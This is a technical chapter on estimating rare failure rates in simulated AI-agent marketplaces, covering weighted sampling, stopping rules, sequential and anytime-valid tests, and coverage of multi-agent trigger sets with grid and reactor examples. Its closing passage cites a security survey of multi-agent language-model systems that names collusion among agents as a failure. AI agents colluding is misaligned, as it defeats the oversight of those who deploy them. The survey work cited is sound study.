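Suppose the team already knows about the demand shock that occurs in one run in 2,000, and includes it in half of its 1,000 runs. Each run with the shock has a weight of (1/2,000)/(1/2), or 0.001. If 93 of these 500 runs fail, the estimated failure rate is 93 × 0.001/1,000, or about 1 in 10,800. That is close to the true rate of 1 in 8,000. Random testing would need many thousands of runs to estimate this rate.

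Most of the gap comes from failures without the shock, which occur about once in 32,000 runs. The 500 ordinary runs will almost never include one. If they did include one, its weight of about 2 would raise the estimate to 0.2%, roughly 17 times the true probability.

For a search that learns, the team needs to know the probability that it would choose each situation, given everything that happened before. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points to a method from ecology. Ecologists who find a rare species in one plot often search the neighbouring plots too. This would exaggerate how common the species is, so they use the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which divides each observation by its probability of being in the sample. The paper recommends developing and testing similar corrections for guided software testing. Such corrections also require that every situation that could fail had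 some chance of selection, because they can't reweight a failure that the search had no chance of observing.

Even when every situation has some chance of selection, the estimated failure probability can be zero. In the marketplace with 1,000 settings, suppose a sampler makes 99% of its draws near the top of the slope and spreads the other 1% evenly over all the settings. The failing settings, 951 to 955, are then drawn only 0.5 times on average in a batch of 10,000 runs, and 61% of batches miss them entirely. In those batches, the estimate and its usual standard error are both zero. If exactly one run fails, its weight of 100 gives an estimate of 1%. The estimates average out at the true value of 0.5%, but no single batch can give an estimate between 0 and 1%.

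Moss and colleagues note that one importance-sampling method for testing self-driving cars relies on an accurate sampling distribution. A testing team can't confirm from a batch without failures that its own distribution is accurate, but it can allow for the largest weight any situation could have. The failure probability p is at most this weight times the sampler's own failure rate. If the draws are independent and come from a fixed distribution, 10,000 runs without a failure bound the sampler's failure rate at 0.03%. With a largest weight of 100, the bound on p is 3%, which is 100 times the bound from 10,000 ordinary random runs without a failure.

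The team can limit the weights by drawing a tenth of its runs from the deployment distribution. No weight can then exceed 10, and 10,000 clean runs give a bound of 0.3%. But the 1,000 runs from the deployment distribution would have given the same bound by themselves. The other 9,000 might have found a failure, but finding none doesn't lower the bound.

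## Rules for when to stop searching

The marketplace team stopped after 1,000 random runs, for reasons not yet explained. The stopping rule can affect what the team may conclude from the same results. Testers use five main kinds of stopping rule.

| Rule | Stop when | What the tester can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | The planned runs, hours or money run out | Whatever the results support |
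| Failure-free runs | A set number of runs finish without a failure | The failure probability is below a chosen bound |
| Sequential test | A running score reaches a pass line or a fail line | The system passed a test with known error rates |
| Levelling-off | Recent runs have added little coverage or few discoveries | This search has become less productive |
| Economic | Another run costs more than the loss it is likely to prevent | More testing isn't worth its cost |

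### Budgets and costs

The simplest rule is a fixed budget, which testers sometimes justify afterwards. *FuzzInsight* (2026) stopped fuzzing neural networks after 15,000 iterations, then reported that coverage had levelled off by that point. When the number of runs is fixed in advance, the results can't influence when the test ends, so the rule of three applies to random runs without correction.

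Dalal and Mallows set out an economic stopping rule in *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (1988). A tester continues while further testing is likely to prevent a loss greater than the cost of that testing. *AdaStop* (2026) gives a simple version for neural networks. If one test costs c and finding a fault is worth v, the tester stops when the estimated chance that the next test finds a fault drops below c/v.

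If a marketplace run costs $2 and finding a failure before release is worth $10,000, the threshold is 1 in 5,000. With a uniform prior, the estimated chance that the next run fails is 1/(n + 2) after n clean runs, so the team stops after 4,999. Under a more cautious version in *AdaStop*, the team continues until the upper end of a confidence interval is below the threshold, which takes about 15,000 runs using the zero-failure bound.

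The value v is hard to choose because it depends on how often the failure would have occurred after release. It also depends on whose losses count, as in Kaur's threshold for release.

### A reactor test that ends in failure

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) discusses a test of the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The design required at most one failure per 1,000 demands, where a demand is a situation in which the reactor must shut down safely. The operator volunteered to demonstrate this with simulated demands representative of real use. The software had to handle 5,000 of them without a failure, although 4,603 are enough to show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

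A test that allows one failure needs 6,636 demands for the same bound. If the software failed on demand 1,000, the operator could ask to continue the test to 6,636 demands. The regulator would refuse, because it won't license safety-critical software with a known fault, however low the failure rate. The operator has to repair the fault, and the regulator then accepts only the failure-free demands since the repair as positive evidence.

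Requiring the repaired version to handle another 4,603 demands without failure ignores both the earlier successes and the failure. Ignoring the successes is cautious, but Littlewood and Wright point out that an early failure may be a sign of poor development or excessive complexity, in which case the repaired version could well have other faults.

They propose two rules that keep the failure in the record. Both start from a uniform prior, which reduces each of the totals above by one, to 4,602 and 6,635.

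- **The bound rule** requires 99% probability that the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands. After a failure and repair, the tester looks up the total for that number of failures, subtracts the demands already run, and requires the rest to be clean. The total is 8,402 for two failures and 10,041 for three.
- **The prediction rule** requires about a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will all be clean. Littlewood and Wright chose 46 so that a test without failures would again take 4,602 demands. The total is 9,229 for one failure and 13,855 for two.

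| First failure occurs on demand | Further clean demands, bound rule | Further clean demands, prediction rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

Every failure makes the next test longer under the prediction rule, but a late failure makes it shorter than the original test under the bound rule. The rules differ because one failure doubles the expected failure probability, from 1/(n + 2) to 2/(n + 2), but raises the 99% bound by only about 44%. Bringing the expected probability back down therefore takes about twice as many demands.

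Littlewood and Wright prefer the prediction rule for safety-critical systems. A 99% probability that the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands leaves a 1% probability that it is worse, and the bound doesn't show how much worse. A prediction about the next 46 demands accounts for that possibility.

Both rules assume that the repair leaves the failure probability unchanged. This is pessimistic if the repair succeeds but optimistic if it introduces a more serious fault, as Littlewood and Wright acknowledge. Even then, the prediction rule gives some protection, because it always requires more than 4,602 failure-free demands from the repaired version, enough to pass the original test without counting any earlier demands.

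### Retrying until the system passes

If a team restarts the same test after every failure, even a system that never improves will eventually pass. Suppose the marketplace must complete 299 runs without a failure, which gives a 95% bound of 1%. A marketplace that fails once in 100 runs passes with probability 0.99^299, or about 5%. The chance that it passes at least one of ten independent attempts is

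1 − (1 − 0.0495)^10 = 0.40.

These attempts also take few runs, because most end early with a failure. On average, the marketplace needs only about 1,900 runs in total to produce 299 clean ones in a row. A report that mentions only the successful attempt would look the same as a report on a system that passed the first time.

Teams usually change something between attempts, such as an agent's instructions. A clean result on the next attempt doesn't show whether the change fixed the fault, in which case the new version should pass, or made no difference, in which case the team has only tried again.

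A team that plans for up to ten attempts can keep the overall chance of wrongly passing such a marketplace at 5% by requiring 525 clean runs in each attempt. The prediction rule controls this chance without limiting the number of attempts, because each failure raises the required total. Reactor software that fails once in 1,000 demands and never improves passes the original test 1.00% of the time, and has only about a 1.05% chance of ever passing under the prediction rule. If the tester instead restarts the original test after each failure, the software is certain to pass eventually.

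### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, from 1945, lets a tester decide as the results arrive. The tester first chooses one failure probability that would be acceptable and another that would not. Suppose the marketplace team chooses 0.1% and 1%, and accepts a 5% chance of error in either direction. The procedure is then:

1. Start with a score of zero.
2. After a clean run, subtract 0.00905. After a failure, add 2.303.
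3. Pass the marketplace if the score falls to −2.944, and fail it if the score rises to 2.944. Otherwise, run another episode.

Each outcome changes the score by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability in the bad marketplace to its probability in the good one. A failure is ten times as likely in the bad marketplace, so it adds ln(10), or about 2.303.

In the sequential test, the marketplace passes after 326 runs with no failures. One failure raises the requirement by about 254 clean runs, and the marketplace fails if two of the first 185 runs fail. A fixed-length test with the same error limits would need 628 runs and allow up to two failures. The sequential test takes about 420 runs on average if the marketplace is good and about 250 if it is bad.

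*AgentAssay* (2026) applies Wald's sequential test to AI agents. In one example, distinguishing a 90% success rate from an 80% rate takes about 109 trials with a fixed-size test. By Wald's standard approximation, the sequential test would average about 54. No other test with the same error rates averages fewer trials when the true success rate is either 90% or 80%.

The team must set the pass and fail lines before testing starts. If it stops between them because the score looks good, the stated error rates no longer apply. Those rates also apply only to the two chosen failure probabilities, so a marketplace that fails in 0.3% of runs could get either verdict.

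### Why a posterior can ignore the stopping rule

Suppose the team wants 95% confidence that its marketplace fails in less than 1% of runs. It could plan 299 runs and allow no failures, 473 runs and allow one, or 628 runs and allow two. A marketplace that fails in exactly 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of passing any one of these plans. But if the team starts with the 299-run plan and extends the test to 473 runs after a failure, that chance rises to 7.6%. If the team is also willing to extend the test to 628 runs, the chance is 9.3%.

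*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the same problem in driving tests, where extending the test gives an unsafe system another chance to pass by luck. The problem also affects Littlewood and Wright's reactor, where a test that accepts either 4,603 clean demands or one failure in 6,636 has a 1.6% chance of passing software that fails once in 1,000 demands, instead of 1%. A confidence statement depends on the stopping rule because it describes how often the whole procedure would go wrong, including when the results differ from those observed.

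A Bayesian posterior depends only on the results that occurred. Suppose the team sees one failure in 473 runs. Any particular sequence with one failure has probability p(1 − p)^472. If the team planned 473 runs from the start, the failure could have come in any of them. If it extended the test because of a failure in the first 299 runs, the failure could have come only in those 299. The probability of the data is therefore multiplied by 473 or 299, but that factor is the same for every value of p, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) gives the same explanation for comparing two hypotheses.

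A tester can therefore stop as soon as the posterior is convincing. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) applies this rule to simulated landings, approving or rejecting a controller when its score crosses one of two thresholds. But the tester must still include every failure, even those from earlier attempts. Suppose the marketplace fails once in each of nine attempts, which total 760 runs, and then completes 299 clean runs. With a uniform prior, the expected failure probability is 0.94% if the tester counts all the runs, but 0.33% if they count only the last attempt.

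*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) distinguishes three meanings of the claim that Bayesians can ignore the stopping rule. The first is that the rule doesn't change the posterior. The second is that the posterior stays calibrated, so claims held with 95% probability are true 95% of the time. The third is that optional stopping doesn't raise the frequency of errors above a stated limit. For the team's extensions, the claim holds in the first sense but not the third, because they pass the 1% marketplace 9.3% of the time.

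Calibration depends on the prior. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) shows that resistance to optional stopping can fail with default priors, which analysts choose for convenience. A regulator using a uniform prior would be poorly calibrated if most of the marketplaces it tested failed in slightly more than 1% of runs.

### Bounds that hold at every moment

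Some error guarantees hold no matter when the tester stops. Statisticians call them *anytime-valid* and explain them with a bet. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the marketplace fails in at least 1% of runs. Each clean run multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + 0.01λ, and each failure multiplies it by 1 − 0.99λ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the bet.

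If the claim is true, the gambler's starting $1 does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The team can therefore check the gambler's total after every run, stop if it reaches $20, and reject the claim with 95% confidence.

| Size of bet (λ) | Clean runs needed if there is no failure | Clean runs needed if there is one failure |
|---|---|---|
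| 1 | 302 | 764 |
| 0.9 | 335 | 582 |
| 0.5 | 601 | 738 |

With the largest bet, a search with no failures needs only three more runs than the fixed test, but a single failure causes a very large loss. The team must choose λ before seeing the results it will apply to. After a failure, it must also keep betting with the money it has left, because starting again with a new dollar would be another way to retry.

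*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses this approach when an auditor chooses test cases based on earlier results. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) apply it to chains of AI agents in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. Their certificate doesn't require independent results, because it limits only the average outcome of the next run given everything before it. With the best choice of bet, the certificate becomes Wald's test.

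*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) uses betting to bound the chance that the next session will show a new kind of failure. New kinds are common early on and would ruin a single gambler betting from the start, so the method divides the stake among gamblers who start at different times. It also averages over different bet sizes. The tester stops when the bound falls below a chosen threshold.

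Li and colleagues tested the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 categories. They drew sessions repeatedly from this collection, so they knew the true chance of a new kind of failure at every point. Their bounds were tighter than those based on the Good-Turing estimate. With a threshold of 10%, testing stopped after 3,045 sessions on average. This threshold is loose, because at most about a fifth of the sessions contained any failure. When they used a cheap automated judge and audited some of its labels, they needed fewer verified labels (896) but more sessions (8,943).

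The method assumes that the chance of a new kind of failure never rises as testing continues. A bound on that chance in earlier sessions then applies to the next one. In a guided search, the chance can rise as the search improves, so this reasoning doesn't work. Li and colleagues allow testers to choose tasks adaptively, but only if they can correct for the choice with known weights.

### When discoveries level off

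A levelling-off rule stops the search when recent runs have produced little that is new. *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (2026) describes such a rule for a tool that looks for differences between database queries. After k iterations in a row without new coverage, the tool estimates a 1/(k + 2) chance that the next iteration will add coverage, and it stops when this estimate falls below a threshold. After eight such iterations, the estimate is 10%. Eight independent trials without a discovery would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of discovery as high as 31% per trial.

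*WM-Cov* proposes a more demanding rule for driving simulators that use AI to generate traffic. Such simulators can produce false failures, such as an emergency stop caused by a broken road on the map. The tester discards these, then stops when all of the following hold over a recent window of runs:

- coverage has grown by less than a chosen amount;
- the number of new kinds of valid failure is below a chosen limit;
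- the uncertainty interval for the failure probability is narrower than a chosen width;
- false failures are rare, and no required category is empty.

One version of this rule checks coverage, new failures and false failures. In a demonstration on runs constructed to resemble a simulator's output, it stopped after 66 runs. A method that selected runs for coverage alone reached higher coverage, but it took 109 runs, some of them invalid. The demonstration does not measure how often the rule would stop before finding an important failure. The researchers also ran a real AI simulator, but they used it to test their record-keeping, not the stopping rule.

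The rule also depends on judgments that may be unreliable. In a blind audit of 141 runs, labels agreed exactly only 41% of the time, mainly because they differed on which failures were duplicates, and duplicates don't count as new kinds of failure. If the search finds no failures, the condition on new kinds is met from the start, so it can't prevent stopping too early. *WM-Cov* does not claim to establish that a system is safe enough, and its stopping rule has not been validated.

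*Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) compared a levelling-off rule with a reference score computed on a grid, in one small scenario where another car cuts in. The rule used two indicators and stopped at 2,750 samples, just as the reference score reached its target of 0.9. One indicator had already passed 0.9 several times while the reference score was still low, so a tester relying on that indicator alone would have stopped too early. One scenario is not enough to show that the two-indicator rule works elsewhere.

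A levelling-off rule can also stop a search far too late, as Lee and Böhme found when linked behaviours inflated the Good-Turing estimate.

### Equal numbers seen once and twice

Another proposed rule compares the number of behaviours seen exactly once, f₁, with the number seen exactly twice, f₂. In a 2023 thesis, Liyanage suggested that once f₁ = f₂, coverage feedback has little remaining influence on a guided fuzzer, so estimates of the total coverage it can reach should be reliable. The tester estimates the total at that point and stops when the fuzzer reaches that coverage.

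The supporting theorem covers only behaviours that are all equally likely. Suppose there are 1,000 behaviours, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per run. After 2,000 random runs, about 271 have appeared exactly once, 271 exactly twice, and 135 not at all. The number seen once is an upper limit on the number unseen, as the theorem requires, but a team that stopped then would still miss more than 13% of the behaviours.

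The limit can fail completely when the probabilities are unequal. If we add 1,000 behaviours that are each a thousand times rarer, f₁ and f₂ still become equal after about 2,000 runs, at roughly 270 each, but more than 1,100 behaviours remain unseen.

*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) named verifying this criterion as the next step. To do this, Attanayake and colleagues' 2026 study plan will compare estimates from guided and unguided fuzzers on real programs, with 30 campaigns for each program. Two fuzzers could agree on a wrong total, so the researchers will also generate ten programs with an exactly known amount of reachable code. Each campaign will last seven days, or up to fourteen if f₁ and f₂ haven't become equal by then. The plan contains no results, so the criterion is still a hypothesis.

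### How driving-system testers decide

*In the Driver's Seat* gives some idea of what companies do in practice, based on interviews with nine people who develop or test self-driving systems at nine companies in six countries. The researchers recruited seven of them through existing contacts and relied on the participants' own accounts, so the interviews can't show how common each practice is.

The participants combined several criteria. One participant compared results with requirements written before testing began, while others used performance and coverage measures to decide whether they needed more tests. Two relied partly on engineering experience when the boundary was unclear. Two said that time and resources also affected how much they tested.

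Two participants described a form of levelling-off for release decisions, in which the company has collected enough driving data and the car's behaviour stays consistent as mileage grows. One of them described releasing the system in phases, each with its own mileage target. Another treated certification tests as a minimum standard and human driving statistics as a higher one.

None of the participants described using a sequential test to decide when to stop, or explicitly comparing the cost of another test with the loss it might prevent. One organised the evidence into a structured safety argument but still found it difficult to decide what counted as "safe enough".

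## Coverage when a failure needs several agents at once

The marketplace team could also stop once its runs have included every combination of agents that might cause a failure. How long that takes depends mostly on how many agents the failure needs. A *trigger set* is a group of agents whose particular states together cause a failure. If the marketplace collapses whenever agents 3, 8 and 21 are all lenders, those three form a trigger set.

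Which agents are involved matters when they hold different positions, for instance because agent 3 finances agent 8. Suppose each agent's type is drawn independently and all four types are equally likely. If any six lenders could cause the failure, random testing would find it almost at once, because about 80% of runs contain at least six lenders. If the failure requires agents 3, 8, 12, 17, 21 and 26 all to be lenders, only one run in 4,096 meets that condition.

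### How many runs cover every combination

There are 4^30 ways to assign types to the 30 agents, or about 10^18. But there are only 435 pairs of agents, each with 16 combinations of types, for a total of 6,960 pairwise combinations. The same calculation gives 259,840 three-way combinations. This is t-way coverage again, with agents as the quantities and types as their values. Covering small sets of agents takes relatively few runs because each run covers 435 pairwise combinations, one for each pair of agents.

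A given combination of t agents appears in a random run with probability 1/4^t, so n runs all miss it with probability (1 − 1/4^t)^n. If there are M combinations, the chance that the runs miss at least one of them is at most M times that figure. Setting the product to 5% and solving for n gives

n = ln(20 × M) / −ln(1 − 1/4^t), or roughly 4^t × ln(20 × M).

For pairs, ln(20 × 6,960) is 11.84, and dividing by 0.0645 gives 184 runs.

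| Agents in the trigger set | Combinations | Random runs that cover them all with 95% probability | Chance that 1,000 runs miss one given set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,960 | 184 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 259,840 | 982 | 1 in 7 million |
| 4 | 7 million | 4,800 | 2% |
| 5 | 146 million | 22,300 | 38% |
| 6 | 2.4 billion | 101,000 | 78% |
| 10 | 32 trillion | 36 million | 99.9% |

The number of agents in the marketplace affects only M, which is inside the logarithm. Going from 30 agents to 300 multiplies the number of three-way combinations by about 1,100, but raises the number of runs needed to cover them only from 982 to about 1,430. The size of the trigger set affects both M and 4^t, so each extra agent in the set multiplies the number of runs by more than four. At the $2 a run assumed earlier, covering all sets of three among 30 agents costs about $2,000, all sets of six about $200,000,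 and all sets of ten about $71 million.

A tester can do better than random by designing the runs to repeat as few combinations as possible. But five agents with four types each have 1,024 possible combinations, and each run can include only one of them, so no design can cover every five-way combination in a thousand runs.

These miss probabilities are consistent with the zero-failure bound of 0.3%. A given set of six agents comes up in 0.024% of runs, so a dozen trigger sets of that size would fit within the bound, as would about 3,100 trigger sets of ten agents, if two rarely occur in the same run. The team can tolerate these trigger sets if a failure probability of 0.3% is acceptable and the population mix stays as it was in testing.

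Covering a combination once may also not expose its failure. If a trigger set of three causes a failure only one time in ten, the chance of seeing no failure in 1,000 runs is 21%, compared with 1 in 7 million if it causes a failure every time.

### Order and timing

The table assumes that only the agents' types matter, not the order in which they act. Suppose a chain of defaults starts only if agent 3 extends credit, then agent 8 cuts its prices, and then agent 21 copies agent 8. Three agents can act in six orders, so if all orders are equally likely, the trigger comes up on average once in 384 runs instead of once in 64. The chance that 1,000 runs miss it rises from 1 in 7 million to 7%. If the failure needs five agents to act in a particular order, there are 120 possible orders, and the chance of a miss rises from 38% to 99%. Covering every set of three in every order takes about 6,600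 random runs, and covering every set of five takes about 3.3 million.

Timing adds still more combinations. If each of the three agents has to act in one particular week of a 13-week run, there are 13^3, or 2,197, combinations of weeks for each combination of types. Covering them all would again take about 3.3 million runs, this time for only three agents. A real failure might need only that the three actions fall within a few days of one another, which would make it much easier to find. The team doesn't know in advance what timing a failure needs, so it can't say which of these lists it should cover.

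### The case for testing small combinations

The best argument for testing only small combinations is that software failures have seldom needed large ones. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system that manages scientific data, and compared them with earlier studies of other software. They counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. For example, the count is two if a microwave oven's controller fails only when the power is on "High" and the timer is set to 20 minutes.

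| Software | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Medical devices (109 recalls) | Testing all pairs of settings could detect 97% of the flaws, and the most complex needed four conditions |
| Mozilla browser and Apache server | One or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six |
| Planning software on the Deep Space 1 spacecraft | Testing all pairs detected over 80% of two classes of bug, but only about half of two others |

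None of the failures for which Kuhn and colleagues had a count needed more than six conditions to trigger. They conclude that if every fault in a class of software can be triggered by n or fewer conditions, testing all combinations of n conditions is effectively as good as testing everything. A device with 20 inputs of ten values each has 10^20 possible settings, but about 20,000 tests could cover every combination of values for any four inputs. They also expected failures in released products to be harder to trigger than failures during development, since testing should have removed the easy ones, but they found no clear sign of this in the data.

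Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn worked, kept collecting such data. NIST's *Our Research Program* says that all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports involved six or fewer variables. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule. It recommends testing all four-way to six-way combinations, but acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

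If the rule held for the marketplace, the team could ignore trigger sets of ten and would need about 101,000 random runs, or fewer designed ones. Its 1,000 runs so far cover nearly all the four-way combinations, but only about 22% of the six-way ones.

A study of this kind can count only failures that somebody has understood, which is one reason for caution. Of 342 recalls of medical devices with software, 233 didn't contain enough information to count the conditions. A fault that needs ten conditions is harder to reproduce and explain than one that needs two, so the missing cases may well be the complicated ones. The browser and server data could be biased the other way, because the researchers assumed more conditions where reports were unclear, so some of the failures they put at six may have needed fewer.

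At least one study also fits the rule poorly. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) planted faults in train-control software and ran combination tests on it. Tests of all pairs found 52% of the faults on average, tests of all triples 57%, and tests of all sets of four 60%. If most faults had needed four conditions or fewer, the last figure should have been far higher. The researchers call the result inconclusive and suggest that the tests might detect more faults if they also accounted for the system's state and timing. Kuhn and colleagues had warned that their approach may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events.

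### Whether a population of agents is like that software

A marketplace depends on sequences of events. An agent's type is fixed at the start of a run, but what it does on day 60 depends on its cash, its notes and what its rivals did on the previous 59 days. The tester doesn't set those values directly, and there are more than four of them. If each agent could be in ten relevant states, a given combination of states in three agents would come up on average once in 1,000 runs, and a search of 1,000 runs would have a 37% chance of missing it.

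It is also less clear why triggers should be small here than in ordinary software, where programmers write each branch and few write one that depends on ten things at once. A marketplace can collapse without anyone having written a rule that makes it do so. But a failure that involves many agents may need only a few to cause it. Two bad lenders might be enough to start a chain of ten defaults if the other eight agents would have defaulted in almost any circumstances. If a reasonable cash reserve at any one of the ten would have stopped the chain, however, all ten belong to the trigger set.

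Nobody seems to have collected the equivalent of Kuhn's failure reports for agents, and existing tests would be a poor source for them. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined test suites for agent harnesses, the ordinary code that surrounds a language model and acts on its output. Among 98 conditions that control orchestration (roughly, which step or agent runs next), the tests exercised every outcome of only 14 and left 62 uncovered. The suites therefore have gaps even for single conditions, let alone pairs.

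*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) points out that a system whose agents delegate work to one another can complete its task even if some delegation paths never run, so a high success rate doesn't show that the tests tried those paths. The paper proposes drawing the declared connections between agents as a graph and counting how many the tests have exercised. This is a useful minimum, but tests that exercise every connection between two agents can still miss a failure that needs five.

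Coverage can also be high because the system is simple. *FLARE* (2026), which presents a fuzzing tool for groups of language-model agents, found that ordinary runs of many current systems already satisfied basic measures of behavioural coverage. The paper attributes this to designs in which simplified agents each do a single task. The tool still found failures in these systems, including four in which agents spoke out of turn.

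### Trigger sets in a power grid

Power grids provide better evidence on large trigger sets, because researchers have simulated them in great numbers. When a transmission line fails, its current moves to other lines, which may overload and fail too. Operators run the grid so that no single failure can set off a large blackout, but two or more failures at once sometimes do.

In *A "Random Chemistry" Algorithm for Identifying Multiple Contingencies that Initiate Cascading Failure*, Eppstein and Hines (2012) searched a model of the Polish grid with 2,896 lines and transformers. They looked for sets of two to five simultaneous outages that cut off at least 10% of the network's nodes from its largest connected part. They counted only minimal sets, which become harmless if any one outage is removed, so they excluded triples that contain a harmful pair.

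| Outages in the set | Harmful sets found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 336 | 338 |
| 3 | 25,059 | 26,900 |
| 4 | 95,677 | Not possible to estimate |
| 5 | 27,171 | Not possible to estimate |

A planner who tested every pair would find the 336 harmful pairs but miss all 25,059 harmful triples. Only about one triple in 150,000 is harmful, compared with one pair in 12,500, but there are so many more triples that the harmful ones outnumber the harmful pairs by about 80 to 1. The smaller number of combinations of five in the table shows only that the search found them less often.

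These figures also don't account for the order of outages. Eppstein and Hines assumed that all the outages in a set happen simultaneously, and acknowledged that order and timing can have important effects that they had not explored.

### Estimating the sets that nobody has found

The estimated totals come from how often the search found something it already had. Suppose it has found 300 different pairs, and on average one find in ten is new. If every harmful pair is equally likely to turn up, a tenth of them must still be unknown, so the total is 300/0.9, or 333. In general, if i sets are known and a new one appears once in every Δ finds,

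estimated total = i × Δ / (Δ − 1).

The list of pairs was almost certainly complete, because more than 700,000 further successful searches after the last discovery found nothing new. For sets of four and five, nearly every find was still new, so Δ was close to 1. This put the formula's denominator close to zero, and the formula could not give a useful answer.

In *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry*, Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein (2014) replaced this formula with a curve fitted to the number of different sets found as the search went on. They also redefined failure as a loss of at least 5% of the grid's load. Three separate searches each led to an estimate of 540 harmful pairs, and a check of all 4.2 million pairs found exactly 540. For triples the estimate was about 64,000, but there are 4 billion triples, too many to check exhaustively.

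The first formula gives too low a total when some harmful sets are harder to find than others, because repeats become common while many sets are still unknown. The check on pairs could not reveal this flaw. *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages* (Clarfeld, Hines and colleagues, 2019) reports that some pairs of lines belong to hundreds or thousands of harmful triples, and that the search found a smaller share of those triples than of others.

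For a larger model based on the western United States, with 12,706 lines and transformers, the curve for triples was too straight to fit, so Clarfeld and colleagues estimated a range of 200,000 to 290,000 harmful triples. The lower end came from the Chao1 estimate. For the upper end, they took the pair of lines that appeared most often in the harmful triples already found and tried it with every possible third line. This gave the true number of harmful triples containing that pair, and so the share of them that the search had found. The search was worst at finding triples of this sort, so assuming the same share for all harmful triples should overestimate the total.

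The marketplace team could copy the second step with few runs. If two lenders keep appearing together in failing runs, it can fix both and try each of the four types for each of the other 28 agents, which is 112 combinations before repeating any. But all these estimates start from failures that the search has found, so a team with a null result has no repeats to count.

### Why grid planners can sometimes stop at pairs

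Harmful triples add little risk to the Polish grid, despite their number, if outages are independent. Clarfeld and colleagues assumed that each line or transformer is out of service for about 0.9 hours a year, or one hour in about 9,600. Harmful triples outnumber harmful pairs by 119 to 1, but each triple is about 9,600 times less likely than a pair because it needs a third outage. The combined probability of the triples is therefore about 1.2% of that of the pairs (119/9,600). The median blackout from a triple was also smaller, so triples contributed less than 1% of the total risk, measured as probability times power lost.

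The same arithmetic gives the opposite answer for the marketplace. One agent in four is a lender, so adding a third agent to a trigger set makes the set only four times less likely to come up. If harmful triples outnumbered harmful pairs by 119 to 1 there too, they would come up about 30 times as often as the pairs. Nobody knows the real ratio for any population of agents, but the grid planners' reason for stopping at pairs doesn't apply here.

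It weakens even for grids when outages have a common cause, such as a storm that brings down neighbouring lines. In the most strongly correlated case that Clarfeld and colleagues tried, the Polish grid's total risk was 5.8 times as high as with independent outages, and the triples' share rose to about 9%. In the western US model, their share rose from 3–5% to 16–24%.

*Group-Testing on Hypergraphs with Variable-Cost Tests* (Clarfeld and Eppstein, 2019) points out that in power grids, most larger sets of outages that contain a harmful set also cause cascades. A simulation with 80 simultaneous outages can therefore reveal that they include a harmful pair. Coverage counts rely on the same property. Crediting a run of 30 agents with covering 435 pairs assumes that a harmful pair would have caused a failure whatever the other 28 agents were.

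In a marketplace, other agents can prevent the failure. Suppose agents 1 and 2 start a chain of ten defaults when both are lenders, unless any other agent is cautious and absorbs the loss. Among 1,000 random runs, about 62 have lenders in both positions, so a pairwise report would show that combination as thoroughly tested. But the failure also requires that none of the other 28 agents be cautious, and both conditions hold in only about one run in 50,000. With 1,000 runs, the team would miss the failure 98% of the time. The trigger set has 30 members rather than two, because the absence of a cautious agent is part of the trigger.

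### Coverage with up to five pedestrians

*Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* measured coverage directly while varying the number of agents. The simulation had a self-driving car on a straight 99-metre road, with one to five pedestrians on the pavements. There were six kinds of pedestrian, ranging from ones that moved at random to ones that learned by trial and error or planned ahead. Each combination of kind and number went through five runs of 100 tests. The study recorded which situations and actions occurred, and how many tests were "interesting", meaning that a pedestrian got in the car's way while the car could still avoid a collision.

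| Pedestrians | Interesting tests with one pedestrian | Interesting tests with five |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.8% | 22.8% |
| Stepping out when the car is near | 11.2% | 38.6% |
| Learning by trial and error | 16.0% | 40.2% |
| Planning ahead | 14.1% | 37.0% |

The random pedestrians had very high coverage of situations and actions but produced the fewest interesting tests, so choosing test agents by coverage alone would have selected the least useful ones. Part of the difference in coverage arose because each test ended as soon as it became interesting, which gave pedestrians that were good at getting in the way less time to generate new situations. With five pedestrians, the learning and planning agents covered more situations than the other purposeful agents.

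The study doesn't show whether higher coverage finds more failures, because its analysis left out whether the car passed or failed. It also doesn't show how many of the interesting tests needed more than one pedestrian. Five random pedestrians who ignored one another would each have a 3.8% chance of getting in the way, so at least one would do so in about 18% of tests. Most of the rise from 3.8% to 22.8% can therefore be explained without any interaction between pedestrians.

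### Showing that a failure needs several agents

Research on the security of language-model agents has the same ambiguity. In *SoK*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 197 works on systems of several such agents and asked what role interaction plays in each failure. A weakness may be the same as in a single agent, interaction may make it more likely or more harmful, or the failure may appear only when agents combine. Some failures, such as collusion, make no sense for a single agent.

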